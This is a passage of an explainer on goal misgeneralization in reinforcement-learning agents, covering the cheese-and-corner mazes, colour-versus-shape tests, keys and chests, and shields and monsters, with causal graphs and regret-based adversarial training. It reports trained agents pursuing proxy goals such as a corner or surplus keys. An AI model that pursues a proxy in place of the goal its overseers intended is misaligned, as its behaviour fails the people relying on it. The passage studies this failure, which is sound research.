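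In CoinRun, an agent might miss the coin because the coin is off the screen for most of a long level. That can't explain why the mouse misses the cheese, because the picture shows the whole maze from the first step. Accidental successes are also easier to rule out in the maze, because the mouse has to leave its route to the corner to reach the cheese, unless the cheese happens to lie on that route.

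### When the cheese is only near the corner

Langosco and colleagues then loosened the tie between cheese and corner by degrees. They trained agents with the cheese at a random place in a region of the upper right corner, and varied the size s of the region from 1 to 16:

G := a random open square in the s × s region at K

A region of size 1 gives the original experiment. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

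It is surprising because the corner soon becomes a poor predictor of where the cheese is. Even if half of the 25 squares in a 5 × 5 region are walls, and the cheese is equally likely to be in any open square, it is in the corner in fewer than one level in ten. A mouse that always stopped at the corner square would fail in most of its training levels.

A mouse that heads for the corner but turns aside when the cheese is nearby would still succeed in nearly every training level. It would fail at test when the cheese is far from the corner. Widening the region therefore rules out the crudest proxy goal but leaves this subtler one, which training would penalize only if the region were much wider.

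There is good evidence that at least one agent behaved roughly like this. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 corner region. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, forcing the mouse to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4%, so the choice was not just random.

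Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese affected where the mouse went, even after they controlled for the number of steps on the route. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the mouse even when the route to it was long. In causal terms, distance is a moderator, because it changes how strongly the cheese's position affects the action, so "goes to the corner" and "goes to the cheese" are both incomplete descriptions of this agent.

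The mouse's network also represents the cheese. It turns the picture into successive stacks of grids called channels, with 128 channels in the stack about halfway through. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these track where the cheese is. They then replaced the contents of those 11 channels with what the network had computed for a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

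The researchers could steer the mouse to some locations, though not all, by raising one number out of 32,768. These interventions change variables inside the policy, between the observation and the action, and show that the cheese influences what this agent does. Moving the actual cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it. An agent trained with the cheese exactly in the corner would have been less likely to develop such channels.

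In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to correct the agent by changing its reward instead of its levels. They trained agents with corner regions of up to size 10, paused training two thirds of the way through, and showed the language model GPT-4 Turbo samples of the agent's behaviour. They then asked it how the training setup might fail. In 80% of queries, its response identified that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

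Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs. They built a new reward function from its preferences and used it for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes. This improved the test score for seven of ten region sizes, most of all for size 4. It did not help for size 1 because, in the graph, they had replaced the reward's mechanism but left the cheese's mechanism in place. If G always equals K in training, any reward for reaching the cheese is also a reward for reaching the corner, however good the preferences used to build it.

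### Why average reward permits the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse how rare the revealing levels can be before training stops working. The proof needs slightly more exact definitions than the ones given earlier. Let V(π, θ) be the average true reward of policy π in level θ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's regret in that level is its shortfall from the best possible policy:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

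where the maximum is over all policies π′. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal has zero regret in it. A level is distinguishing, for a chosen threshold C, if at least one such policy has regret greater than C.

The definition includes "at least one" because a mouse can satisfy the proxy goal without harming the true one, for example by going to the corner first and then walking back for the cheese. Moving the cheese doesn't always make a level distinguishing. If walls cut the cheese off completely, no policy can get any reward in that level, so every policy has zero regret.

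Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward over the training levels. Suppose a share α of these levels is distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, while in deployment the distinguishing share is β, which is larger. Suppose also that training may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training may stop at is the best possible for the proxy goal in deployment and has

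average regret in training ≤ α

average regret in deployment > βC

The first line is the earlier bound on the proxy policy's loss in training. The second line holds because the policy loses more than C on a share β of the deployment levels. With the earlier values α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy is good enough for training but loses more than 0.5 per level in deployment.

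Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, called minimax expected regret. Instead of the average over a fixed set of levels, training now considers the distribution of levels on which the policy's regret is greatest, and tries to make that worst case as small as possible. If Λ stands for any distribution of levels, a policy π that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst case satisfies

regret(π, deployment) ≤ max regret(π, Λ) ≤ ε

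where the maximum is over all Λ. The first inequality holds because deployment is one of the distributions that the maximum covers. For the second, a policy that can see the whole level can do the best thing in each one, so the smallest possible worst case is zero. The share α does not appear anywhere. A kind of level that makes up one in a million of the training levels counts as much as a common one.

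Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in 1,000, and compare two mice. The first always runs to the corner and never finds cheese anywhere else. The second goes for the cheese but has a 1% chance of getting lost in any level. The first collects an average of 0.999 pieces per level and the second 0.99, so the corner runner has the higher average reward. But its worst-case regret is 1, compared with 0.01 for the other mouse.

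Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every distribution of levels is an approximate solution to the minimax problem. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level. Every policy may then have some regret in the worst case, and training gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below the lowest achievable worst-case regret.

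### An adversary that searches for the revealing intervention

Training for the worst case requires a way to find it. In the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, a second program, the adversary, selects levels in which the current policy seems to have high regret. As the policy trains on these levels, its regret in them falls, and the adversary selects others.

In causal terms, selecting a new distribution of levels is a soft intervention on the level generator. The adversary therefore searches for an intervention that reveals a difference between the policy's goal and the rewarded goal. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is highest when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary collects levels of that kind even if nobody suspected in advance that the mouse was heading for the corner.

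Regret is a better target for this search than a low score, as the two forecasters from the barometer example show. A stormier season lowered both scores to 84%, so the needle reader did no worse than the pressure reader. Pushing the needle down every day put the needle reader 56 percentage points behind. An adversary looking for regret would therefore choose the push, while one looking for low scores might choose a climate in which nobody can forecast rain, and would learn nothing about the needle.

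Something similar happened when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimised the mouse's reward. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it collected had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. Agents trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores up to 4,096 levels from the generator and trains the agent again on those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Both methods have to estimate the best possible reward in each level, either from the highest reward the agent has earned there or with a program that works out the shortest route to the cheese. The second approach is easy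 in a small maze but rarely possible elsewhere.

### Results with the corner and with a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the corner maze on a 13 × 13 grid, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. In a share of levels, which they varied from one in 100,000 to one in ten, the cheese could be anywhere. Agents from ordinary training still went to the corner until these levels made up about 10% of the total. These agents did well when the cheese was in the corner and usually reached the corner when it was elsewhere, so a loss of skill does not explain the failure.

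An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million training steps contain at least 1.56 million episodes. When 1% of episodes had the cheese in a random place, the agent trained on at least 15,000 of them and still misgeneralized. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, so the share of such levels needed in training differs between setups.

All the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so with far fewer revealing levels. ACCEL with the exact route finder was robust at every nonzero share the researchers tried. They also tested one agent from each training setup in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. With better methods or larger shares, the mouse found the cheese in more positions but still missed it in some. The shift from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese was gradual, much as in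 the experiment with larger corner regions.

In a second environment, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and both can be anywhere in the maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and dish are apart, and touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first loses the cheese. Ordinary training generalized correctly here once about 1% of levels were distinguishing.

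This threshold depends on how the observation represents the dish. The observation was a stack of grids, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish's position in six of them but the cheese's in only one, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they marked each in only one grid, every method was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Both setups have the same causal graph and the same correlation between cheese and dish. Only the mechanism that produces the observation differs, and this changed how easily the agent learned the proxy.

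Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. That fits Theorem 1, because more training should bring the policy closer to the best average and so reduce ε. At lower shares, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The regret-based methods fell short of Theorem 2 because a real adversary cannot search every distribution of levels. Prioritized replay can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. ACCEL's edits did not move the cheese, so ACCEL could copy a revealing level but not create the first one, and it failed when the share of such levels was zero. A variant that could put the cheese anywhere succeeded even then. But to write such an edit, someone has to realize that the cheese's position might change, which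 is part of what the designers originally overlooked. Poor regret estimates can also mislead the adversary, as they did in the study's keys-and-chests environment.

The method also requires the reward to be correct in the levels the adversary finds, as it is when the cheese is away from the corner. The next maze has no reward rule that covers the test levels.

### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

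In the second maze of Langosco and colleagues, the goal object was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the mouse could not rely on location to find it. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the mouse had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

To draw the graph, it helps to treat the two features as positions, namely where the mouse would find something yellow and where it would find a line:

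```
goal object's position  --->  position of yellow  --->  observation
goal object's position  --->  position of a line  --->  observation
observation             --->  action              --->  reward
goal object's position  --->  reward
```

The two positions have a common cause, because colour and shape belong to one object. They are equal in every training level, so no amount of training on those levels can distinguish them. At test time, the generator sets them independently.

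The test also removes a variable, because the program rewarded the mouse for touching the yellow line and the test mazes have no yellow line. In the corner maze, the reward rule already covered cheese in unusual places, but here someone has to decide how the old rule extends to two new objects. A mouse that goes to the gem has misgeneralized if the designers wanted lines but generalized correctly if they wanted yellow things, and the training data doesn't record which they wanted. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the mouse was meant to collect lines.

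Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this situation using causal diagrams that represent a distribution shift as an intervention. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, for every training distribution, exactly the same policies are best for both. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is capable in training. They prove that if the two goals diverge substantially outside training, this method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

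The result is close to Theorem 1, but it doesn't depend on training being approximate. With a yellow line in every level, a policy can be perfect in training and still pursue either feature. An adversary would not help by itself, because it could not calculate the regret of choosing the gem until someone assigned the gem a value. The proof by Friedl and colleagues does not show how likely each outcome is, since a real training method may strongly favour one feature.

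In this maze, the mouse appeared to favour colour. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 episodes. Langosco and colleagues left out cases where it could only reach the gem by passing through the red line, and they note that it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

The preference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent often could not see the line. In the original setup, the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined a sample of 100 levels and found that the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The two objects therefore differed unintentionally in visibility as well as in colour and shape.

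A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. It goes to whichever one it can see, and chooses at random if it can see both or neither. It would then reach the gem first in

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

of episodes. Visibility could therefore raise the share from 50% to about 65%, but 89% is still well above that. The agent probably did prefer the gem, though less strongly than the original figure suggests.

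### Red and green channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek wanted to know whether the agent really preferred colour to shape. To train many agents, they simplified the game by using 5 × 5 mazes with no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that were always large enough to survive the shrinking. Training an agent then took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

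For each experiment, the researchers usually trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. Even an agent heading straight for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. They measured skill separately by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

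Most of the agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. A few had no preference but were just as skilled. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the test line green instead of red, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because neither test line was yellow.

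The explanation lies in how the picture reaches the network. It arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Bright | Bright | Dark |
| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright | Dark |
| Red line | Bright | Dark | Dark |
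| Green line | Dark | Bright | Dark |
| Blue line | Dark | Dark | Bright |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by using the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, and an agent that uses only the red channel does the same when the line is green. A blue line is dark in both channels, which may be why some agents lost skill when the test included one.

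The original agents may therefore have seemed to prefer yellow because they relied on one color channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that most agents relied on the green channel in the game's usual mazes because the background textures are not evenly spread over the three channels. With plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents in these plain mazes had to choose between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

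If the channel explains everything, the agents that most prefer a green line to a red one should also most prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This was largely true, though one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, less than the researchers had expected. Shape probably plays some part. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel and prefers the line to the gem must be responding to something besides brightness. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it ranked objects by shape first and colour second.

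Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, visible in only one color channel, against a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. When the agents were given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Both objects are bright in the red channel, so the choice of channel cannot explain which object an agent pursues, and the researchers say they do not know what does.

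### The same training, different proxies

The agents in each of these experiments had the same network design, reward and level generator, and therefore the same causal graph. They differed only in their random seed, yet some followed the red channel and others the green. A graph of the environment can show which proxies are available but not which one a particular agent will learn.

One could add the seed to the graph as another cause of the policy:

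```
level generator  --->  policy
random seed      --->  policy
```

These arrows describe training, so changing the seed after the policy is frozen has no effect. This is also why the 102 episodes measure how consistently a trained agent chooses, while the 100 agents measure how consistently the method produces agents that choose that way. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, and the preference for the gem over the red line was common in the larger study too. Differences between agents only became obvious when the test line was green.

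Some differences between agents are rare enough that a few repeated runs would miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the highly skilled agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines with a single-channel colour, although it had trained in the same way as the rest.

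Brown and Young, however, found that agents tended to generalize more by shape than by colour. They trained the agents to reach one of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes, and then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. The most influential feature was the cross shape, and the least influential was the colour black. Brown and Young attribute this to the known biases of convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so the type of network cannot be the whole reason.

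Image size may explain part of the difference, but the particular colours and shapes probably matter as well. In the largest mazes of the original game, an object that was still visible after the image was shrunk covered only one to four pixels, too few to show much shape. Brown and Young used 8 × 8 mazes in images of 128 × 128 pixels, so each square was up to 16 pixels wide. But squares in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were about 12 pixels wide, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so their results show a tendency across many goals but not how much the result for a single goal would vary between seeds.

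The experiments also suggest that earlier training, not only chance, affects which feature an agent follows. Some agents were trained on one object and then on a second that shared a feature with it, such as a cross of a different colour. The shared feature became more attractive to them, while the second object's new feature gained much less influence than it would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the objects could significantly change the agent's final preference. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same levels and still follow different features, because one had already learned a feature that worked.

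## Keys and shields: tools collected after they stop being useful

In two games, the proxy is a tool that helps the agent earn reward. The agent collects keys, which open chests, or shields, which protect it from monsters, and it keeps collecting them when they no longer help. In CoinRun and the mazes, by contrast, reaching the proxy earned the agent nothing by itself. The corner of the maze was worth visiting only because the generator had put cheese there.

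### From a proposal to an experiment

Matthew Barnett proposed the game of keys and chests in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, another game from the Procgen suite. The agent moves through a maze and picks up every key it steps on. Stepping on a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. Any key opens any chest, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests.

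Barnett planned to train an agent in mazes with few keys and many chests, where it could do well just by looking for keys because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same habit would fill its inventory but bring little reward. Barnett compared this to human appetite. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that food is plentiful, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to have children.

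A reader of the proposal added that the analogy also works in reverse. Sunlight and company were plentiful for our ancestors, and many people now lack them but make little effort to get more. Similarly, an agent that has always had chests nearby in the game may never have learned to look for one, which could lower its score even if it has no special interest in keys.

Readers also disagreed about what the experiment could prove. Some were interested in mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for the actions that best serve some objective. One of them doubted that collecting keys would be enough to show this, since a very simple policy might do it. Another thought it hardly mattered how the network chooses its actions, because the danger comes from skills that carry over to new situations when the goal does not. Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two handwritten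 programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, to see which it resembled.

Langosco and colleagues make a claim only about behaviour. They point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and their experiments do not test for mesa-optimization. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes reversed that ratio. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

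### A proxy that causes the reward

The causal graph for this game, again a reconstruction, needs more variables than the basic template:

```
level generator  --->  keys in maze    --->  observation
level generator  --->  chests in maze  --->  observation
observation      --->  action          --->  keys collected
keys in maze     --->  keys collected  --->  chests opened
action           --->  chests opened   --->  reward
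chests in maze   --->  chests opened
```

In this example, a causal path runs from the keys collected through the chests opened to the reward, whereas in the template no arrow leads from the proxy variable to the reward, so changing the proxy alone would not affect it. Giving the agent an extra key in a training maze would usually let it open another chest and so earn more reward.

How much a key is worth depends on the number of chests. If the agent can reach everything and has time to use its keys, then

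chests opened := min(keys collected, chests in maze)

Each key lets the agent open one more chest until it has as many keys as there are chests, and further keys add nothing. The number of chests therefore moderates the effect of keys on reward. Training levels had fewer keys than chests, so every key could open a chest, but in the test levels half of the keys had no chest left to open.

The test changed how many keys and chests the generator put in the maze, but not the equation above, the reward rule or the policy. Every chest still needed a key, so an agent that ignored keys would have earned nothing. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent can ignore the end of the level and still collect every coin.

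This difference matters for one possible remedy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a model might learn the true cause of its reward from invariant predictors, which are relationships that hold across several training environments. That could help with the corner of the maze, which does not cause reward. But keys are a true cause of reward in every maze that has chests. The agent has to learn how their effect depends on the number of chests, and it gets no practice with surplus keys if it trains only in mazes where chests outnumber keys.

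Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because they provide more frequent signs of success than chests do. But a skilled agent uses nearly every key it finds in training, so it should collect keys and open chests about equally often. Timing may matter more, since the agent always gets a key before it opens a chest. In training, picking up a key also raises the reward the agent can expect, so a learning algorithm that works properly will reinforce this behavior.

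### What the surplus keys cost

Collecting useless keys takes time, and the agent's training objective discounts later rewards. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest at step s adds 0.999^(s − 1) to the objective.

Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and it takes ten steps to walk from any object to the next. Seven of the keys are useless, and collecting them takes 70 steps. A chest that the agent opens 70 steps late keeps

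0.999^70 ≈ 0.93

of its value, so the detour costs only about 7% of a chest if it delays just the last one. But the agent may also run out of time. In a later version of the game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an episode lasts at most 128 steps. With the same distances, three possible routes compare as follows:

| Route | Steps at which chests open | Discounted reward without a time limit | Discounted reward with a limit of 128 steps |
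|---|---|---|---|
| A key, then a chest, three times | 20, 40, 60 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Two chests early, the last one after all the keys | 20, 40, 130 | 2.82 | 1.94 |
| All ten keys, then the chests | 110, 120, 130 | 2.66 | 1.78 |

An agent that collects every key loses between 2% and 8% of the total when there is no limit. The limit raises the loss to between 33% and 38% because the agent reaches the last chest two steps too late.

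The same habit loses very little reward in training. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that collects all the keys first opens its chests at steps 40, 50 and 60. Its discounted reward is 2.86, about 1% less than the best route earns. Every training level here may penalize the proxy slightly, whereas in the corner maze rare levels penalized it heavily and the rest did not penalize it. An imperfect training process can just as easily fail to correct the proxy in either case.

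Langosco and colleagues report that the agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. If the average simply counts opened chests, opening a chest late does not lower it, so delay alone is unlikely to be the reason. Either the agent left chests unopened, or the test mazes had fewer chests that it could open.

### Keys in the inventory display

The game displays the keys in the inventory as icons in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent left one or more chests unopened because it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons. This mistake loses the whole chest, whereas a 70-step detour loses the equivalent of 7% of one.

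The display adds an arrow to the graph from the keys collected to the observation. In training, an agent that used each key soon after finding it would rarely have seen more than one or two icons. At test, it could have a long row of icons, with no loose keys left in the maze and few chests to pursue. This may be why the icons became a distraction, although nobody has tested this explanation.

The mistake also suggests that the agent is drawn to anything on the screen that looks like a key. It already has the keys that the icons represent, so an agent that aimed to own keys would gain nothing by going to the icons. These episodes are weaker examples of goal misgeneralization than the ordinary detours, because an agent that keeps trying to reach something unreachable is not pursuing any goal very competently.

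### Wanting keys or taking keys first

A simple priority rule would produce the same detours even if the agent didn't value keys. The rule is to go to the nearest key while any are left in the maze, and otherwise to go to the nearest chest. An agent that follows this rule collects every key before it opens the last chest, and it does nearly as well as possible in training.

Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that valued having keys should stop opening chests and keep the keys it has. In the experiment, the agent usually went on to the last chest, which is evidence against reading "wants keys" as "values having keys."

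A more plausible version is that the agent values picking up keys more than opening chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a proxy goal of this kind, which gives a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, a key is worth nine times as much as a chest.

Moving a key further away could separate this goal from the priority rule. Put the agent in a corridor with one key in its inventory, a loose key a steps away on one side and a chest b steps away on the other. (A second chest behind walls keeps the episode from ending when the first one opens.) If the agent goes to the key first, it reaches the chest 2a steps later than it could have. If it goes to the chest first, it reaches the key 2b steps later. With a discount as slight as 0.999, the cost of a short delay is nearly proportional to its length, so an agent that values a key w times as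 much as a chest should go to the key first only if

2a < w × 2b, or a/b < w

With w = 9, the agent should go to the chest once the key is more than nine times as far away as the chest. An agent with the strict priority rule goes to the key at any distance. An agent with the intended goal goes straight to the chest, because it can reach only one chest and already has a key for it. The test contains only familiar objects, so a surprising result would be hard to attribute to an unfamiliar situation.

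A turn towards the chest would rule out the strict rule, but the agent might still follow a looser one, such as taking any key within 30 steps before looking for a chest. Varying the distances to the key and the chest would help, since the point at which the agent switches to the chest should depend on the ratio of the distances if it is weighing values, and only on the distance to the key if it follows the looser rule.

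The agent may also have no single goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment and found that the agents generally pursue a mixture of possible goals, often with no obvious reason for choosing one over another. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment influence the choice. Collecting keys while "sometimes" visiting chests could well be such a mixture, and the number of icons on the display could be one of those features.

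### Three keys and ten chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mouse in a 13 × 13 maze. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the mouse could open at most 3 chests in either. The researchers trained each agent for 400 million steps, twice as many as in their cheese mazes, and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training.

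The labels are only approximate in this game. If all ten keys lie on the shortest route through the three chests, collecting them takes no extra time and the level does not distinguish the two goals. In an ordinary level, collecting keys too early can waste quite a lot of time if the layout is unlucky.

With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, the same share as in the corner maze. To check that the agents were still competent, the researchers measured how many keys the mouse carried on average in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can never use more than three keys in these levels, so a higher average is a sign that it collects too many. The average varied with the share of distinguishing levels as one would expect if the low scores came from pursuing keys.

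The replication helps rule out two explanations. In the original game, the agent might have collected too many keys because it confused loose keys with inventory icons. In the new version, the observation has separate grids for loose keys and the inventory, and the mouse still collected too many. The mouse could also see the whole maze, so a limited view did not cause its failure. One reader of Barnett's proposal had expected the failure to be more likely if the agent saw only a small area around it, since an agent with a full view could more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest.

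The mouse may simply have been bad at finding rare chests, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, and these agents did not do well on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. Each kind of training apparently prepared the mouse for whichever object was scarce during training. The two groups of agents may have learned different goals, or each may have lacked practice in finding the object that was plentiful in its training.

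The original test changes the number of keys and the number of chests at once, so it can't separate these explanations. A test with 3 keys and 3 chests would help. Chests would be as rare as in the distinguishing levels, but there would be no surplus keys. If the mouse still did badly, the problem would be finding chests or planning a route between them. If it did well, the surplus keys would be the more likely cause of its low score in the original test.

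### When the adversary underestimates regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried their regret-based methods, which rely on the adversary accurately estimating how far the policy falls short of the best possible reward. In this game, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training.

Working out the best possible reward is much harder here than in a maze with one piece of cheese. The researchers wrote a program that tries every sensible order of collection. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys and put them in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave the keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. That gives

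720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600

sequences. The program calculates the discounted reward for each from the shortest paths between the objects and takes the highest. With this exact figure, ACCEL, the method that makes small edits to stored levels, was robust for every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried.

The other way to estimate the best possible reward, from the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level, works badly when the agent rarely succeeds by luck, as in levels with only three chests. Suppose the best possible reward in such a level is 2.89, the mouse averages 1.78, and its best attempt so far earned 1.94. Its true regret is 1.11, but the estimate is only 0.16. In an ordinary level where the mouse averages 2.5 and once earned 2.8, the estimate is 0.3. The adversary would choose the ordinary level, although the other one would teach the mouse far more.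 (These numbers are invented, apart from those in the table of routes.)

With this estimate, the adversary failed to select distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training distribution. This harmed ACCEL more than it harmed prioritized level replay, which is less flexible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility made it more vulnerable to biased estimates. If ACCEL wrongly rates a level as valuable, it can fill its store with similar levels.

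Another version of ACCEL had an edit that made either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels under either way of estimating regret, even when the original training levels included none. In causal terms, the edit intervenes directly on the moderator. Like the edit that could move the cheese, it only works if someone already suspects what might change.

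### Shields and monsters

Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, has a similar structure. Its 14 × 14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple is worth 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, which loses 1 point if a monster hits it while it has no shield. If it has a shield, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and its shield count.

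Shields are valuable early in an episode, when one can save more points than an apple provides. On each turn, a monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent cannot simply outrun it, and the monster remains after hitting the agent. In one episode that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent lost one point at step 10, one at step 11 and two at step 12. It then picked up a shield, and at step 13 it destroyed a monster without losing any points.

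The value of shields depends on the monsters:

```
shields collected  --->  unshielded hits  --->  reward
monsters left      --->  unshielded hits
shields collected  --->  monsters left
apples collected   --->  reward
```

The number of monsters left is the moderator, as the number of chests was in the other game. A shield can prevent a hit while any monsters remain, but it is worthless once they are all gone. Each shield that stops a monster also destroys that monster, so five monsters can use up at most five shields. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

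The keys-and-chests game has no equivalent of the third arrow because the generator fixes the number of chests at the start. In Monster Gridworld, using shields removes the monsters that make shields useful, so the agent helps cause the shift. The agent also does this in the tree-harvesting game, where the effect is more dramatic.

### Episodes of 25 and 200 steps

Shah and colleagues intervened on episode length. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. For each training episode length, they trained ten agents, left out the best and the worst, and ran each of the remaining eight for 100 episodes.

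In the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present. After that, trained agents have often destroyed them all. If the last monster disappeared at exactly step 25, an agent in 25-step episodes would never act without monsters around. In 100-step episodes, it would do so 75% of the time, and in 200-step episodes, 87.5% of the time.

The agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step episodes. The agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, these two agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they were no longer seeking shields and only walked over some by accident.

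More training on short episodes would probably not have fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues trained every agent for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. An agent trained on 25-step episodes therefore completed at least 120 million of them, while one trained on 200-step episodes completed at least 15 million. The agent with the most episodes generalized worst, because nearly all of its episodes ended before shields became useless.

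The failure was only partial. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the short episodes, from preferring shields only while monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring shields over apples. The agent's behaviour at test fell between these two. In Shah and colleagues' videos, it keeps picking up many extra shields after the monsters have gone but also collects apples, while the agent trained on 100-step episodes switches almost entirely to apples. The case is therefore less clear-cut than that of the mouse that goes to an empty corner, and saying that the agent prefers shields to apples would overstate what it learned.

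### Information that training did not use

Shah and colleagues point out that the short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart. The agent earned points for eating apples but never for picking up a shield, so someone who watched these episodes could work out that shields would be useless without monsters. In the maze with the yellow line, by contrast, no number of episodes would have shown whether the designers cared about colour or shape.

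But reinforcement learning does not require the agent to learn this. When monsters are nearly always present, always collecting shields earns about as much reward as collecting them only when they are useful. Even if the agent destroyed the last monster at step 22, it would have only three steps left, enough for perhaps one more apple. The training rewards were correct and informative, but choosing the wrong policy barely reduced them.

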